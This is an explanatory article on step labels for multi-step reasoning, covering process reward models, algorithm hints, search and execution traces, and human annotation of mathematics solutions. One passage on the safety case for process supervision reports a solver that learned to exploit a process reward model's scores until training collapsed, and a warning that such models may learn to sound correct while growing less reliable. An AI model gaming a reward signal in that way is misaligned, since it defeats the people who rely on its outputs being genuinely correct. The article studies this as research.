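# Labels for Intermediate Reasoning Steps: Where They Come From and How They Fail

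## What a step label is and how it enters training

A language model that solves a problem in several steps can learn from two kinds of training signal. An *outcome label* applies only to the final answer. A *step label* applies to one intermediate step and gives either the correct content of that step or a verdict on it. Training with step labels is called *process supervision*. Step labels come from programs, human annotators, proof checkers and other models, and each source introduces its own errors.

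Take a small problem. Someone has 3 boxes of 4 apples, gives away 5 apples and then doubles what is left. A correct solution has three steps:

1. 3 × 4 = 12
2. 12 − 5 = 7
3. 7 × 2 = 14

Suppose a model writes "12 − 5 = 8" as step 2 and then computes 8 × 2 = 16. The outcome label for this solution is "wrong", because the correct answer is 14. A step label would either mark step 2 as wrong or give the correct result, 7.

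An outcome label can also reward a bad solution. A model that writes 12 − 5 = 8 and then 8 × 2 = 14 has made two mistakes, but it gets full marks because 14 is the correct answer. This is much more common on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians check solutions from a dozen open models. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on the competition problems of the MATH dataset, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes at any given difficulty.

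### Written steps and latent steps

The three lines above are a *trace*, a written sequence of steps that precedes an answer. A model can also hold an intermediate result without writing it down, in the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at any one position and layer is a *hidden state*. The model uses the last layer's hidden state $h$ to compute a probability for every possible next token, $\text{softmax}(Wh)$, where $W$ is a table of learned weights and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. Ordinarily the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

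In latent reasoning, the model feeds its hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of picking a token, repeats this for several rounds, and returns to text only for the answer (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*). An intermediate result held in a hidden state is called a *latent step*. In the apple problem, one hidden state might encode 12 and the next 7, and only "14" would appear as text. A hidden state is a list of numbers that nobody can read by eye, so an annotator can't mark it right or wrong. The label for a latent step therefore usually supplies the content that the hidden state should encode, such as the 12 or the 7.

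### Three places where a label can enter

A verdict usually trains a second model and leaves the solver alone. This second model is a *process reward model* (PRM), which reads a solution and outputs, at the end of each step, a probability that the step is correct. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, write in essentially this form:

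$$L_{\text{PRM}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled steps, $y_i$ is 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 for a step labelled wrong, and $p_i$ is the PRM's probability that step $i$ is correct. Training adjusts the PRM to reduce the loss. Suppose the faulty apple solution has labels 1 and 0 for its first two steps, and the PRM outputs 0.9 and 0.6. The loss is $-(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.4)/2 \approx 0.51$, nearly all of it from step 2. If the PRM lowers its score for step 2 to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.11. If the labeller had missed the mistake and given step 2 a 1, training would push the PRM's score for "12 − 5 = 8" towards 1 as strongly as it would for a correct label, because the loss has no term for how reliable the labeller is.

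An outcome reward model uses the same loss, but with a single term for the whole solution (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Math-Shepherd*, 2023).

PRMs differ in what their scores measure. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some PRMs estimate the chance that a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer, which is different from whether the latest step is right. After the wrong step 12 − 5 = 8, for example, a strong solver might correct the error and still reach 14, so the chance of success is above zero.

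A label that supplies content can train the solver directly, as text to imitate. The model sees the problem $x$ and a correct trace with its answer, and training raises the probability of each token $w_t$ given everything before it:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})$$

After "12 − 5 =" the target is 7. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.25, that token adds $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$ to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. If the trace had an 8 there instead, training would push the model towards 8 in the same way. Some datasets keep only the arithmetic from the trace. In GSM8k-Aug, the set of 385,000 grade-school examples that Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) use in *SIM-CoT*, the apple solution would be <<3×4=12>><<12-5=7>><<7×2=14>>. This loss gives the 7 the same weight as a bracket or any other token.

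A latent step has no token for the loss to act on, and the label has to act on the hidden state. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{ans}} L_{\text{ans}} + \lambda_{\text{step}} L_{\text{step}}$$

$L_{\text{ans}}$ is the next-token loss on the final answer only. $L_{\text{step}}$ measures how badly the latent steps fit their labels, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. There are several ways to measure the fit. Some methods compare each latent step with a target list of numbers. Wei and colleagues instead attach a second network during training, a decoder, which receives only the latent step $z_k$ and has to write out the text $s_k$ of the corresponding step:

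$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\log p_{\phi}(s_{k,t} \mid z_k, s_{k,<t})$$

The subscript $\phi$ stands for the decoder's weights. The correction passes back through the decoder into $z_k$ and then into the solver. The decoder is discarded after training.

In the apples example, suppose there are two latent steps, one for 12 and one for 7, followed by the written answer. The decoder recovers 12 with probability 0.8 and 7 with probability 0.5, and the model gives 14 a probability of 0.9. Counting only those number tokens, $L_{\text{step}} \approx 0.22 + 0.69 \approx 0.92$ and $L_{\text{ans}} \approx 0.11$, so with both weights at 1 the total is about 1.02. If $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ is 0, only the outcome label remains and the loss is 0.11, which leaves training little to correct even though the second hidden state yields a 7 only half the time. Even when the step loss is included, nothing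 in the sum requires the model to use the 7 when it writes 14.

### After the first mistake

Step 3 of the faulty solution, 8 × 2 = 16, is awkward to label because the multiplication is correct but the 8 comes from an earlier error. Zheng and colleagues call the correctness of such later steps ambiguous. Most work on PRMs follows what we can call the *first-error convention*, under which only the labels up to and including the first wrong step carry independent information. Researchers then either drop the later steps or mark them all wrong.

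*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) drops the steps after the first mistake. This OpenAI study produced PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels from human annotators. Under its rule, the faulty apple solution gets the labels 1 and 0 for the first two steps and no label for step 3. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule because finding the first mistake takes an annotator about as much work as judging the whole solution without an answer key, and because it keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple. On a wrong solution, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also drops the later steps, to avoid confusing the model during training.

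*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) marks the later steps wrong, which gives 1, 0, 0. The best justification comes from *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which attaches the label to the *prefix*, the solution so far. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too.

The choice affects what the PRM learns. If the later steps are left out of training, the PRM's score for "8 × 2 = 16" depends on how it generalises. If they are included and labelled wrong, the PRM learns to give a valid multiplication a low score because of an earlier error. Results under the two rules are not directly comparable, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had to set aside the default score of the PRMBench benchmark because it counts only the erroneous steps themselves as wrong. Both rules also work poorly for a solution that corrects itself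 ("12 − 5 = 8, no, 7"). Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main definition and treat it separately.

### Using and testing a PRM

The commonest use of a PRM is *best-of-N* selection. A solver produces N solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores them, and the top-scoring one becomes the answer. This needs a single number per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, Wang and colleagues take the lowest, and Gadetsky and colleagues take the last. Suppose a PRM gives the correct apple solution 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, and the faulty one 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7:

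| Rule | Correct solution | Faulty solution |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Lowest | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Last | 0.95 | 0.70 |

All three rules pick the right solution here, though the last-step rule has the smallest margin. The choice of rule seems to matter little in practice. Choosing among 1,860 candidates per problem on competition mathematics, Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of problems using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the lowest step score. An outcome reward model reached 72.4%, and taking the most frequent answer reached 69.6%.

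Best-of-N is graded on final answers, so it is an indirect test of whether a PRM can find mistakes. The ProcessBench benchmark tests that directly. It has 3,400 solutions, and for each one the model under test must name the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. A PRM does this by naming the first step whose score falls below a threshold, usually 0.5. On the faulty apple solution only "step 2" counts, and "step 3" is a miss. If $a$ is the accuracy on faulty solutions and $b$ the accuracy on correct ones, the benchmark's score is their harmonic mean:

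$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

F1 usually combines precision and recall, but here it is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $a$ and $b$, so it is low when either one is low. A PRM that approves everything has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ and scores 0, where a plain average would give it 0.5. Scores usually appear multiplied by 100. In 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured scores of about 80 to 85 for four commercial models prompted to act as judges.

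The two tests can give very different results. Zheng and colleagues measured an average F1 of 31.5 for the Math-Shepherd PRM, whose labels come from final answers, and 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K. Gadetsky and colleagues later used each PRM to choose among eight solutions per problem, and both averaged 60.4% across three benchmarks. Perfect selection would have scored 69.1%, so a better PRM could have scored higher. A good best-of-N result is therefore fairly weak evidence that a PRM's labels were right.

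### Why researchers wanted step labels

One reason was *credit assignment*, which means working out which parts of a solution made it right or wrong. A step label locates the error, while an outcome label on the answer 16 shows only that at least one of the three steps is wrong. Lightman and colleagues argue that outcome labels make credit assignment even harder on difficult problems, because most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere and marking one more as wrong teaches the model very little.

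The early evidence was mixed. On grade-school problems, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found outcome labels an efficient way to get correct answers, but recommended step-level feedback, or something close to it, when the reasoning itself has to be correct. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, and found that process supervision did better even on final answers. Their large outcome and process models had learned from different data, which made the comparison hard to interpret. They therefore also trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers, and step labels again did better.

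The other reason was safety. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of that study, argued that process supervision directly rewards a model for reasoning that humans endorse, whereas outcome labels may reward a bad process that happens to end well. Safer methods often reduce performance, and this loss is known as the alignment tax. Here the tax was negative, at least in mathematics, because the method OpenAI considered safer also worked better. OpenAI said it did not know how far this would hold in other domains.

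The experiments supported the performance half of this argument much more than the safety half. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not train the solver on those rewards, so they could not observe how a solver behaves when it is rewarded for steps that look correct. Later work gives some cause for worry. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a PRM which rewards plausible steps may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter solver on the scores of a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, and training collapsed within 50 iterations as the solver learned to exploit the scores. The same solver trained without trouble on a PRM that had used no correctness labels, so not every PRM causes this collapse.

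Much of the progress in reasoning models came from outcome labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) traces the gains in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning on results that a program can check. Step labels remain attractive where no such check exists, as with a proof, which has no final answer to compare with a key.

The 2023 argument works only if the labels are right, since a PRM that learned from a label approving "12 − 5 = 8" will reward that step. The solver also has to get its 14 from the 7 rather than through a shortcut, and it may not. On one logic benchmark, most of the latent-reasoning methods that Cui and colleagues tested were about as accurate with their latent steps removed. For any set of step labels, it therefore matters both whether the labels are right and whether the model uses what they teach.

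## Labels recorded from algorithms and simulators

The easiest way to label steps is to run a program that already solves the task and log what it does. A short script for the apple problem computes 12 and 7 before reaching 14, and if it prints each value, the printout is a set of step labels. No one has to judge the steps, and the script can produce as many examples as training needs. Barring bugs, the labels also contain no random errors. They can still mislead a model, because the log covers only one way of solving the task, the variables someone chose to record and the inputs someone chose to run.

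### Hints in the CLRS benchmark

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to carry out textbook algorithms such as sorting. For the field's standard benchmark, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues implemented 30 algorithms and logged the state of each one as it ran (*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, 2022). Researchers call each logged state a *hint*.

Bubble sort is a simple case. It compares neighbours in a list and swaps any pair that is in the wrong order. Working from the left on the list 3, 1, 2, it does this:

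| Step | Comparison | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1, swap | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 3 and 2, swap | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 2, leave | 1, 2, 3 |

Each hint holds the current order and the two positions that the algorithm compares next. The order is stored as pointers: each element points to the one before it, and the first points to itself. After step 1, the 3 points to the 1 and the 2 points to the 3. The final answer uses the same format, so the order in the last hint should match it.

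The model is usually a *graph neural network*. For sorting, it has one node per list element, each with a hidden state. At every step the nodes exchange messages and update their hidden states, and a small decoder predicts the next hint from the updated states. As with latent steps, the loss is the sum of an answer term and a step term, with the hints as the step labels.

The model gets no hints at test time, so it continues from its own predictions. Researchers typically train on lists of up to 16 elements and test on lists of 64, hoping that a model that has learned the rule for a single step can apply it more times on a longer list.

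### Search traces

A log can also be written as text for a language model to imitate. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) does this with the CLRS hints. For sorting, the text gives the whole list after each step.

The best-known text traces come from A\*, an algorithm that finds the shortest route to a goal. A\* keeps a list, the *frontier*, of places it could visit next. For each place, it adds the distance travelled from the start to an estimate of the distance left to the goal, called the *heuristic*, and it always visits the place with the lowest total. In a maze, the heuristic can be the number of columns plus the number of rows between a cell and the goal.

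Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, wrote the search down using two operations. "Create" adds a cell to the frontier, and "close" takes it off when the search visits it. Take a maze three cells wide and two high, with the start at (0, 0), the goal at (2, 1) and a wall at (1, 1). In their format, a trace looks like this:

```
create 0 0 c0 c3
close  0 0 c0 c3
create 1 0 c1 c2
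create 0 1 c1 c2
close  1 0 c1 c2
create 2 0 c2 c1
close  2 0 c2 c1
create 2 1 c3 c0
close  2 1 c3 c0
```

The first two numbers in each line are the cell's coordinates, and the last two are the cost so far and the estimated cost to go. The plan comes after the trace: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1).

After the fourth line, cells (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a total of 3, so A\* could visit either. If it tries (0, 1) first, it hits a dead end and the trace is one line longer, but the plan is the same. Both traces are valid runs of A\*, but next-token training on one penalizes a model for writing the other. Lehnert and colleagues therefore made two datasets, one with a fixed rule for ties and one that broke ties at random.

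Their main result was that small models trained from scratch on traces and plans, with a tenth as many training examples, found optimal routes more often than a larger model trained on plans alone. The trace-trained models reproduced the whole trace, often thousands of tokens long, without error on more than 90% of test mazes. This was strong evidence in 2024 that recorded steps could teach planning. Training on traces required fewer solved mazes but probably not less computation, because the traces made each output 10 to 100 times longer. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the content of the traces and how much from the extra computation that longer outputs allow, so later researchers trained models on traces swapped between problems.

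The advantage was smaller on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto docks. With 175 million parameters, the trace-trained model solved 93.2% of puzzles optimally and the plan-only model 90.0%. Lehnert and colleagues then sampled 32 traces per puzzle from a 45-million-parameter trace-trained model, kept the shortest one if it was shorter than the original and ended in an optimal plan, and trained again. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% optimally with traces 26.8% shorter than those of A\*. A\* was therefore a useful starting point but not the best procedure for this model.

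Omissions from the log also matter. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) applied A\* to logical proofs, where each step derives a new statement from earlier ones. A Searchformer-style trace lists the statements the search added and visited, but not which earlier statements each one came from, so a reader generally can't recover the proof from it. Opedal and colleagues logged the premises and the rule with every step. Training based on A\* raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of correct proofs on the ProofWriter dataset from about 0% to as much as 93.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given examples in its prompt, reached 79.6%.

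Opedal and colleagues also compared traces from different heuristics and found that a more efficient search can produce worse labels. A perfect heuristic gives the true remaining distance to the goal, so its traces go almost straight there. Dijkstra's algorithm is A\* with that estimate set to zero, and it explores much more. On ProofWriter, where the search spaces are small, imitating A\* traces gave better accuracy than imitating Dijkstra's. On a dataset with larger search spaces, Dijkstra's traces did best and traces from the perfect heuristic led to poor accuracy, probably because they depend on information that the model cannot easily compute. Opedal and colleagues expect more data to narrow the gap.

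A program can also judge steps. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) study a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. They label each state by whether the target is still reachable without backtracking. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 13. The step 2 × 3 = 6 keeps the target reachable, since 6 + 7 = 13. The step 2 + 3 = 5 does not, because no operation on 5 and 7 gives 13. This label measures exactly whether a step is promising, but it would be a poor measure of whether a step is valid, since the arithmetic in 2 + 3 = 5 is correct.

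### Program execution and simulation

Any program that runs can be a source of labels, including one that nobody would call an algorithm for reasoning. Here is the apple problem as a function that takes the number of boxes:

| Line that runs | Local variables afterwards |
|---|---|
| call with boxes = 3 | boxes = 3 |
| total = boxes × 4 | boxes = 3, total = 12 |
| rest = total − 5 | boxes = 3, total = 12, rest = 7 |
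| return rest × 2 | returns 14 |

Meta trained its Code World Model, a language model for code, on records of this kind. In the format that *CWM* (2025) describes, the model receives the code and a starting point, then predicts each line that runs and the resulting local variables. An unchanged variable can appear as two dots to save space, as in an example from *Debugging code world models* (2026).

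These labels are meant to teach a model what code does as well as what it looks like. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), the Code World Model can reliably predict how Python programs execute line by line. A survey, *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), reports that execution traces and other data from running code also improved performance on downstream tasks.

Meta's records leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as writing to a file. If the number of apples per box were a global variable and another function had changed it, the label "total = 12" would still be right, but the trace would not include the change that explains it. From part of the data, Meta also dropped traces that had more than 10,000 line events or were larger than one megabyte, so that part lacks long computations.

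*CodeAlchemy* (2026) inserted 15 to 25 logging points into each program and ran it three times with the same random seeds. It discarded about 75% of the files because their traces were empty or differed between runs, which left 1.3 million pairs of code and trace. Discarding inconsistent traces keeps out label noise, but it also leaves few programs in the training data whose behaviour depends on timing or the outside world, and a model is especially likely to make wrong predictions about those programs.

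Physics simulators yield labels in the same way. A simulator stores the position and velocity of every object and updates them in small time steps, so its log gives the state of each object at every step. The log records the simulated motion exactly, but that motion only approximates real motion. For example, if a ball is dropped from 10 metres and the time step is 0.1 seconds, a common update rule first raises the speed to 0.98 metres per second and then moves the ball down 0.098 metres, to a height of 9.902 metres. Without air resistance, a real ball would be at 9.951 metres. The simulated ball stays too low on every later step, so the error is label bias, which averaging over more examples won't remove.

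A program that draws scenes can supply its list of objects as labels, including objects completely hidden behind others. A model can't learn the labels for these hidden objects from the picture alone, just as it may be unable to learn the choices of a perfect heuristic.

### Do hints improve answers?

Veličković and colleagues called hints fundamental to progress in algorithmic reasoning. A year later, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, who included two of the benchmark's creators, were more cautious. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023), they observed that predicting hints made models follow the algorithm more closely but had less effect on the accuracy of the final answer.

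Hint-ReLIC uses hints differently. It replaces the usual loss for predicting hints with one that trains the model to form similar representations of two inputs whenever the algorithm's next step is the same on both. For example, bubble sort, working from the left, begins with the same swap on the list 2, 1, 3 as on the list 2, 1, 5, 3, because the extra 5 doesn't affect that step. This loss teaches the model to ignore parts of the input that don't affect the next step, which should help on longer inputs.

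A few months later, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) went further and argued for dropping hints altogether. One objection was that someone has to design hints for every algorithm, and each hint must be predictable from the one before in a single round of messages. A different architecture may also need different hints.

Another objection was that hints impose an order of work that may not suit the network. Insertion sort moves one element at a time left into place. A graph neural network in which every node is connected to every other can instead compare each element with all the others at once and find its correct predecessor, which is the largest element smaller than it.

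Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested this by training models on insertion sort with and without hints and running them on lists of 64 elements. After every step, they decoded a full set of pointers and measured what share matched the model's own final answer. The model trained without hints had almost all of its final pointers after the first few steps. The model trained with hints has separate decoders for the hints and the answer, and the pointers from its answer decoder reached their final values more gradually, in a partly sequential order, so the hints had changed how the model worked.

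The hint decoder's pointers should converge on the final answer, because insertion sort ends with a sorted list, but the model struggled to learn this relation. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova concluded that a model may learn to produce the hints and the answer as separate tasks. As with latent steps, no part of the loss links the answer to the hints.

They then improved the training without hints. Their model kept the extra computation that hint prediction normally involves but had no targets for it, and it ignored the elements' original positions where these don't affect the answer. For some tasks they also added an invariance term of their own. Any sorting algorithm that works by comparisons behaves identically on two lists with the same relative order, such as 3, 1, 2 and 30, 4, 9, so the term trains the model to represent them similarly. The scores below are test F1 in per cent, which for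 pointers is simply the share that the model gets right:

| Training | Insertion sort | Heapsort | Dijkstra | Floyd–Warshall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints as targets | 75.3 | 32.1 | 93.4 | 46.5 |
| No hints, standard | 77.3 | 68.5 | 95.0 | 40.8 |
| Hint-ReLIC | 92.7 | 95.2 | 97.7 | 72.2 |
| No hints, improved | 90.7 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 42.2 |
| No hints, improved, with invariance term | 98.7 | 98.7 | – | – |

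The main result is a score of 98.7% on sorting without hints, compared with a previous best of 95.2%, which Hint-ReLIC reached on heapsort. This lead depends on the invariance term. Without that term, the score is 90.7%, with a standard error of about 8 points across training runs, which is lower than Hint-ReLIC's score on each of the four sorting algorithms. The term needs no step labels, but it relies on knowledge of how comparison sorts behave.

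Hint-ReLIC beat the improved model without hints on nine of the eleven graph tasks where both have scores, sometimes by a lot, as with Floyd–Warshall. It also beat the standard model that Bevilacqua and colleagues ran without hints on every task except breadth-first search and binary search. Overall, the evidence is strong against using hints as plain targets but much weaker against using hints at all. Even the improved model with no hints and no invariance term beat the plain-target approach on 14 of 18 tasks.

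### The dispute since 2024

The most striking later result in favour of hints came from the same two critics. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) built a model that restricts each node and edge to one of a fixed set of states after every step, so it can't carry arbitrary hidden states forward. These states correspond to the hints, and the model handles numbers such as path lengths separately. Trained with hints, it scored perfectly in tests on several graph algorithms, and its design let them prove that what it had learned was correct for any input.

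This fits their earlier finding. An ordinary network can reach the answer without using the hints, because its hidden state carries plenty of other information. In the discrete model, the labelled states are almost all that passes between steps, so the answer has to depend on them. The discrete model also takes more design work. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had to modify the benchmark's hints for depth-first search to fit the architecture, and *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) still describes finding the right hints as "important and non-trivial".

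For more conventional models, the evidence is mixed. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a version of the benchmark with much larger graphs, notes that running without hints may even help. In *FloydNet* (2026), hints helped on six tasks, including depth-first search and several dynamic programming problems, but not on most others. Predicting hints takes extra memory, so the models with hints had 8 layers and those without had 32 to 80. Because of this difference in depth, the comparison can't show whether the hints themselves hurt performance.

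Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, returned to the standard model and found that its loss on the answer fell quickly while its loss on the hints hardly moved. When they applied the answer decoder to the model's hidden states at step 4, they already got a fully sorted list for 32 of 64 inputs, although insertion sort needed 14 or 15 steps on every one. Their loss curves cover only 1,000 training updates, compared with 10,000 in the 2023 studies, so a longer run might have fitted the hints better. The early answers still agree with what Rodionov and Prokhorenkova saw in models without hints.

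Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a discrete model for insertion sort, and its results show how much can depend on a single missing label. The model received labels for each element's role (such as "the value now moving left") and for the values themselves. One node had access to the whole list and could in principle work out when an element had reached its place. But the model sorted 0% of lists correctly, even at the training length of 16, until it was also given a label for that yes-or-no fact, which raised accuracy to 100%, including on lists of 128.

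### Fitting every hint and still failing

A model that reproduces every hint may still not have learned the algorithm. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) found this with breadth-first search in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*. Breadth-first search starts at one node of a graph, reaches its neighbours at the first step, their neighbours at the second, and so on. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far.

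They trained a model 23 times from different random starting points, on 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes, then tested it on much larger graphs made of long chains of tightly connected clusters. Six of the 23 models failed on the deepest of these, even though all six reproduced every hint on every training graph. Each of the six was correct for a number of steps, then marked nodes as reached long before the search could have reached them. One was exact until step 16 and had marked all 1,024 nodes as reached by step 17.

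The training hints could not rule this out, because 99% of the training graphs were at most five steps deep. After step 5, only 156 of the 61,200 nodes in the training set were still unreached, so almost every later hint marked all nodes as reached. A hidden state that slowly drifts towards "reached" fits such labels as well as a real search does. This model took each node's neighbour count as an input, and values that were rare in training set off the drift. Either capping that input or adding 200 dense graphs to the training set removed every failure.

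Some of the benchmark's own models failed in a similar way without that input, so the problem is not limited to one design. The study covers only one algorithm, but the underlying problem is general. When a model fits correct labels perfectly, this shows only that it can reproduce the steps on inputs like those in the log. With a program, it is easy to log unusual inputs as well.

A harder limit is that a program must exist to produce the labels. Veličković and colleagues began with 94 algorithms and data structures and kept 30. They excluded NP-hard problems, for which no known algorithm is fast on every large input, because they could not reliably generate correct answers at scale. An argument in ordinary prose usually has no program to log, so someone has to read the steps and judge them.

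## Labels from human annotators

Human annotators can assess almost any kind of argument, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree fairly often, particularly about where a solution first goes wrong.

### How OpenAI made PRM800K

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had a model based on GPT-4 write solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers then judged the solutions step by step, and the data company Scale helped run the work. The labellers saw the correct final answer, which could alert them to their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one approach.

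OpenAI's labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. The instructions allowed about 30 seconds to verify a step, and labellers who needed pencil and paper had to mark the step negative for being badly explained. A correct but terse step could therefore get the same label as a wrong one, so a PRM trained on these labels partly learns whether a step is easy to follow.

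One problem in the dataset asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The answer is 40,000. The model's solution starts like this:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| States the goal | Neutral |
| Proposes to factor both numbers | Neutral |
| Claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ | Negative |

The third step is wrong because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. The labeller stopped there, after less than five minutes, so the remaining 13 steps have no labels, including several that correctly count the prime factors of 20!.

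Before the main phase, OpenAI gave every labeller 30 screening questions and admitted only those who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. Each later round contained 10 to 20 more test questions, and OpenAI removed labellers whose quality dropped too far. It collected almost 1.1 million labels, then took out the test questions and the solutions that labellers could not finish. The remaining labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

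OpenAI also chose which solutions to label. In each of ten rounds, the latest PRM scored many solutions per problem, and labellers mostly received the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer. Lightman and colleagues call these *convincing wrong-answer solutions*. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each, so labels for them are likely to be useful for training. In smaller experiments, where a large PRM stood in for the labellers, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as this kind of selection to reach the same performance. In those experiments, retraining the selecting PRM between rounds, as OpenAI did for the real dataset, was unstable and brought no further gain.

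The resulting PRM also beat the outcome reward model on recent science and mathematics exams. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for picking the most frequent answer.

### DeepMind's earlier study

A few months earlier, DeepMind had collected a much smaller set of labels for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues used grade-school problems and showed annotators the reference solution. Annotators looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that is incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Even with grade-school problems, only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed a test that required three correct judgements out of four. The final training set had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels.

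The main comparison did not use these labels for training. One model learned by imitating written solutions, and another by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. They gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time. But among solutions with a correct answer, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained a wrong step.

Those two step-error rates are averages over annotators. The rates were 4.8% and 7.9% if both annotators had to mark an error, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one was enough. The order is the same either way, but because annotators disagreed, each rate is about four times as high under the second rule.

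Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on final answers. It agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with labels based on final answers 77% of the time. They suspected that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally, and they warned that this might not hold outside grade-school mathematics. The model's agreement with the human labels may help explain why step labels improved final answers so little in this study. Both studies used models that are now far behind the best, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

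### Concept labels for birds

In image datasets, annotators can answer the same questions about every picture. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which Wah, Branson and colleagues released in 2011, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Online workers labelled the photographs for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black, and recorded how certain they were. These attributes serve as step labels for a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts the labelled concepts and then uses those predictions to predict the species.

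The labels for individual photographs are noisy, so Koh, Nguyen and colleagues merged them by species in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

Merging the labels for each species by majority vote removes most of the random errors. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a majority vote over 60 photographs will almost never be wrong. But merging adds some label bias where birds of one species look different. A male red-winged blackbird is black and a female is streaky brown, so if most of the photographs show males, the vote gives the females the wrong colour. It also assigns wing colours to birds whose wings are out of view.

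A step in a written solution usually occurs only once, so researchers can't pool votes from similar steps. They have to pay several people to judge the same solution instead.

### How often annotators agree

Raw agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

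Correcting for chance agreement makes a big difference in the DeepMind study. On the training solutions, which came from problems the model usually got wrong, annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. (These figures are slightly too high because the researchers used the same solutions to screen out unreliable annotators.) On solutions with a correct final answer, annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether every step was right, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were sound, and the reported figures imply that chance alone would give about 80% agreement: (0.87 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.35. Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that wrong answers often come from fairly clear mistakes, while mistakes that leave the answer correct can be more subtle.

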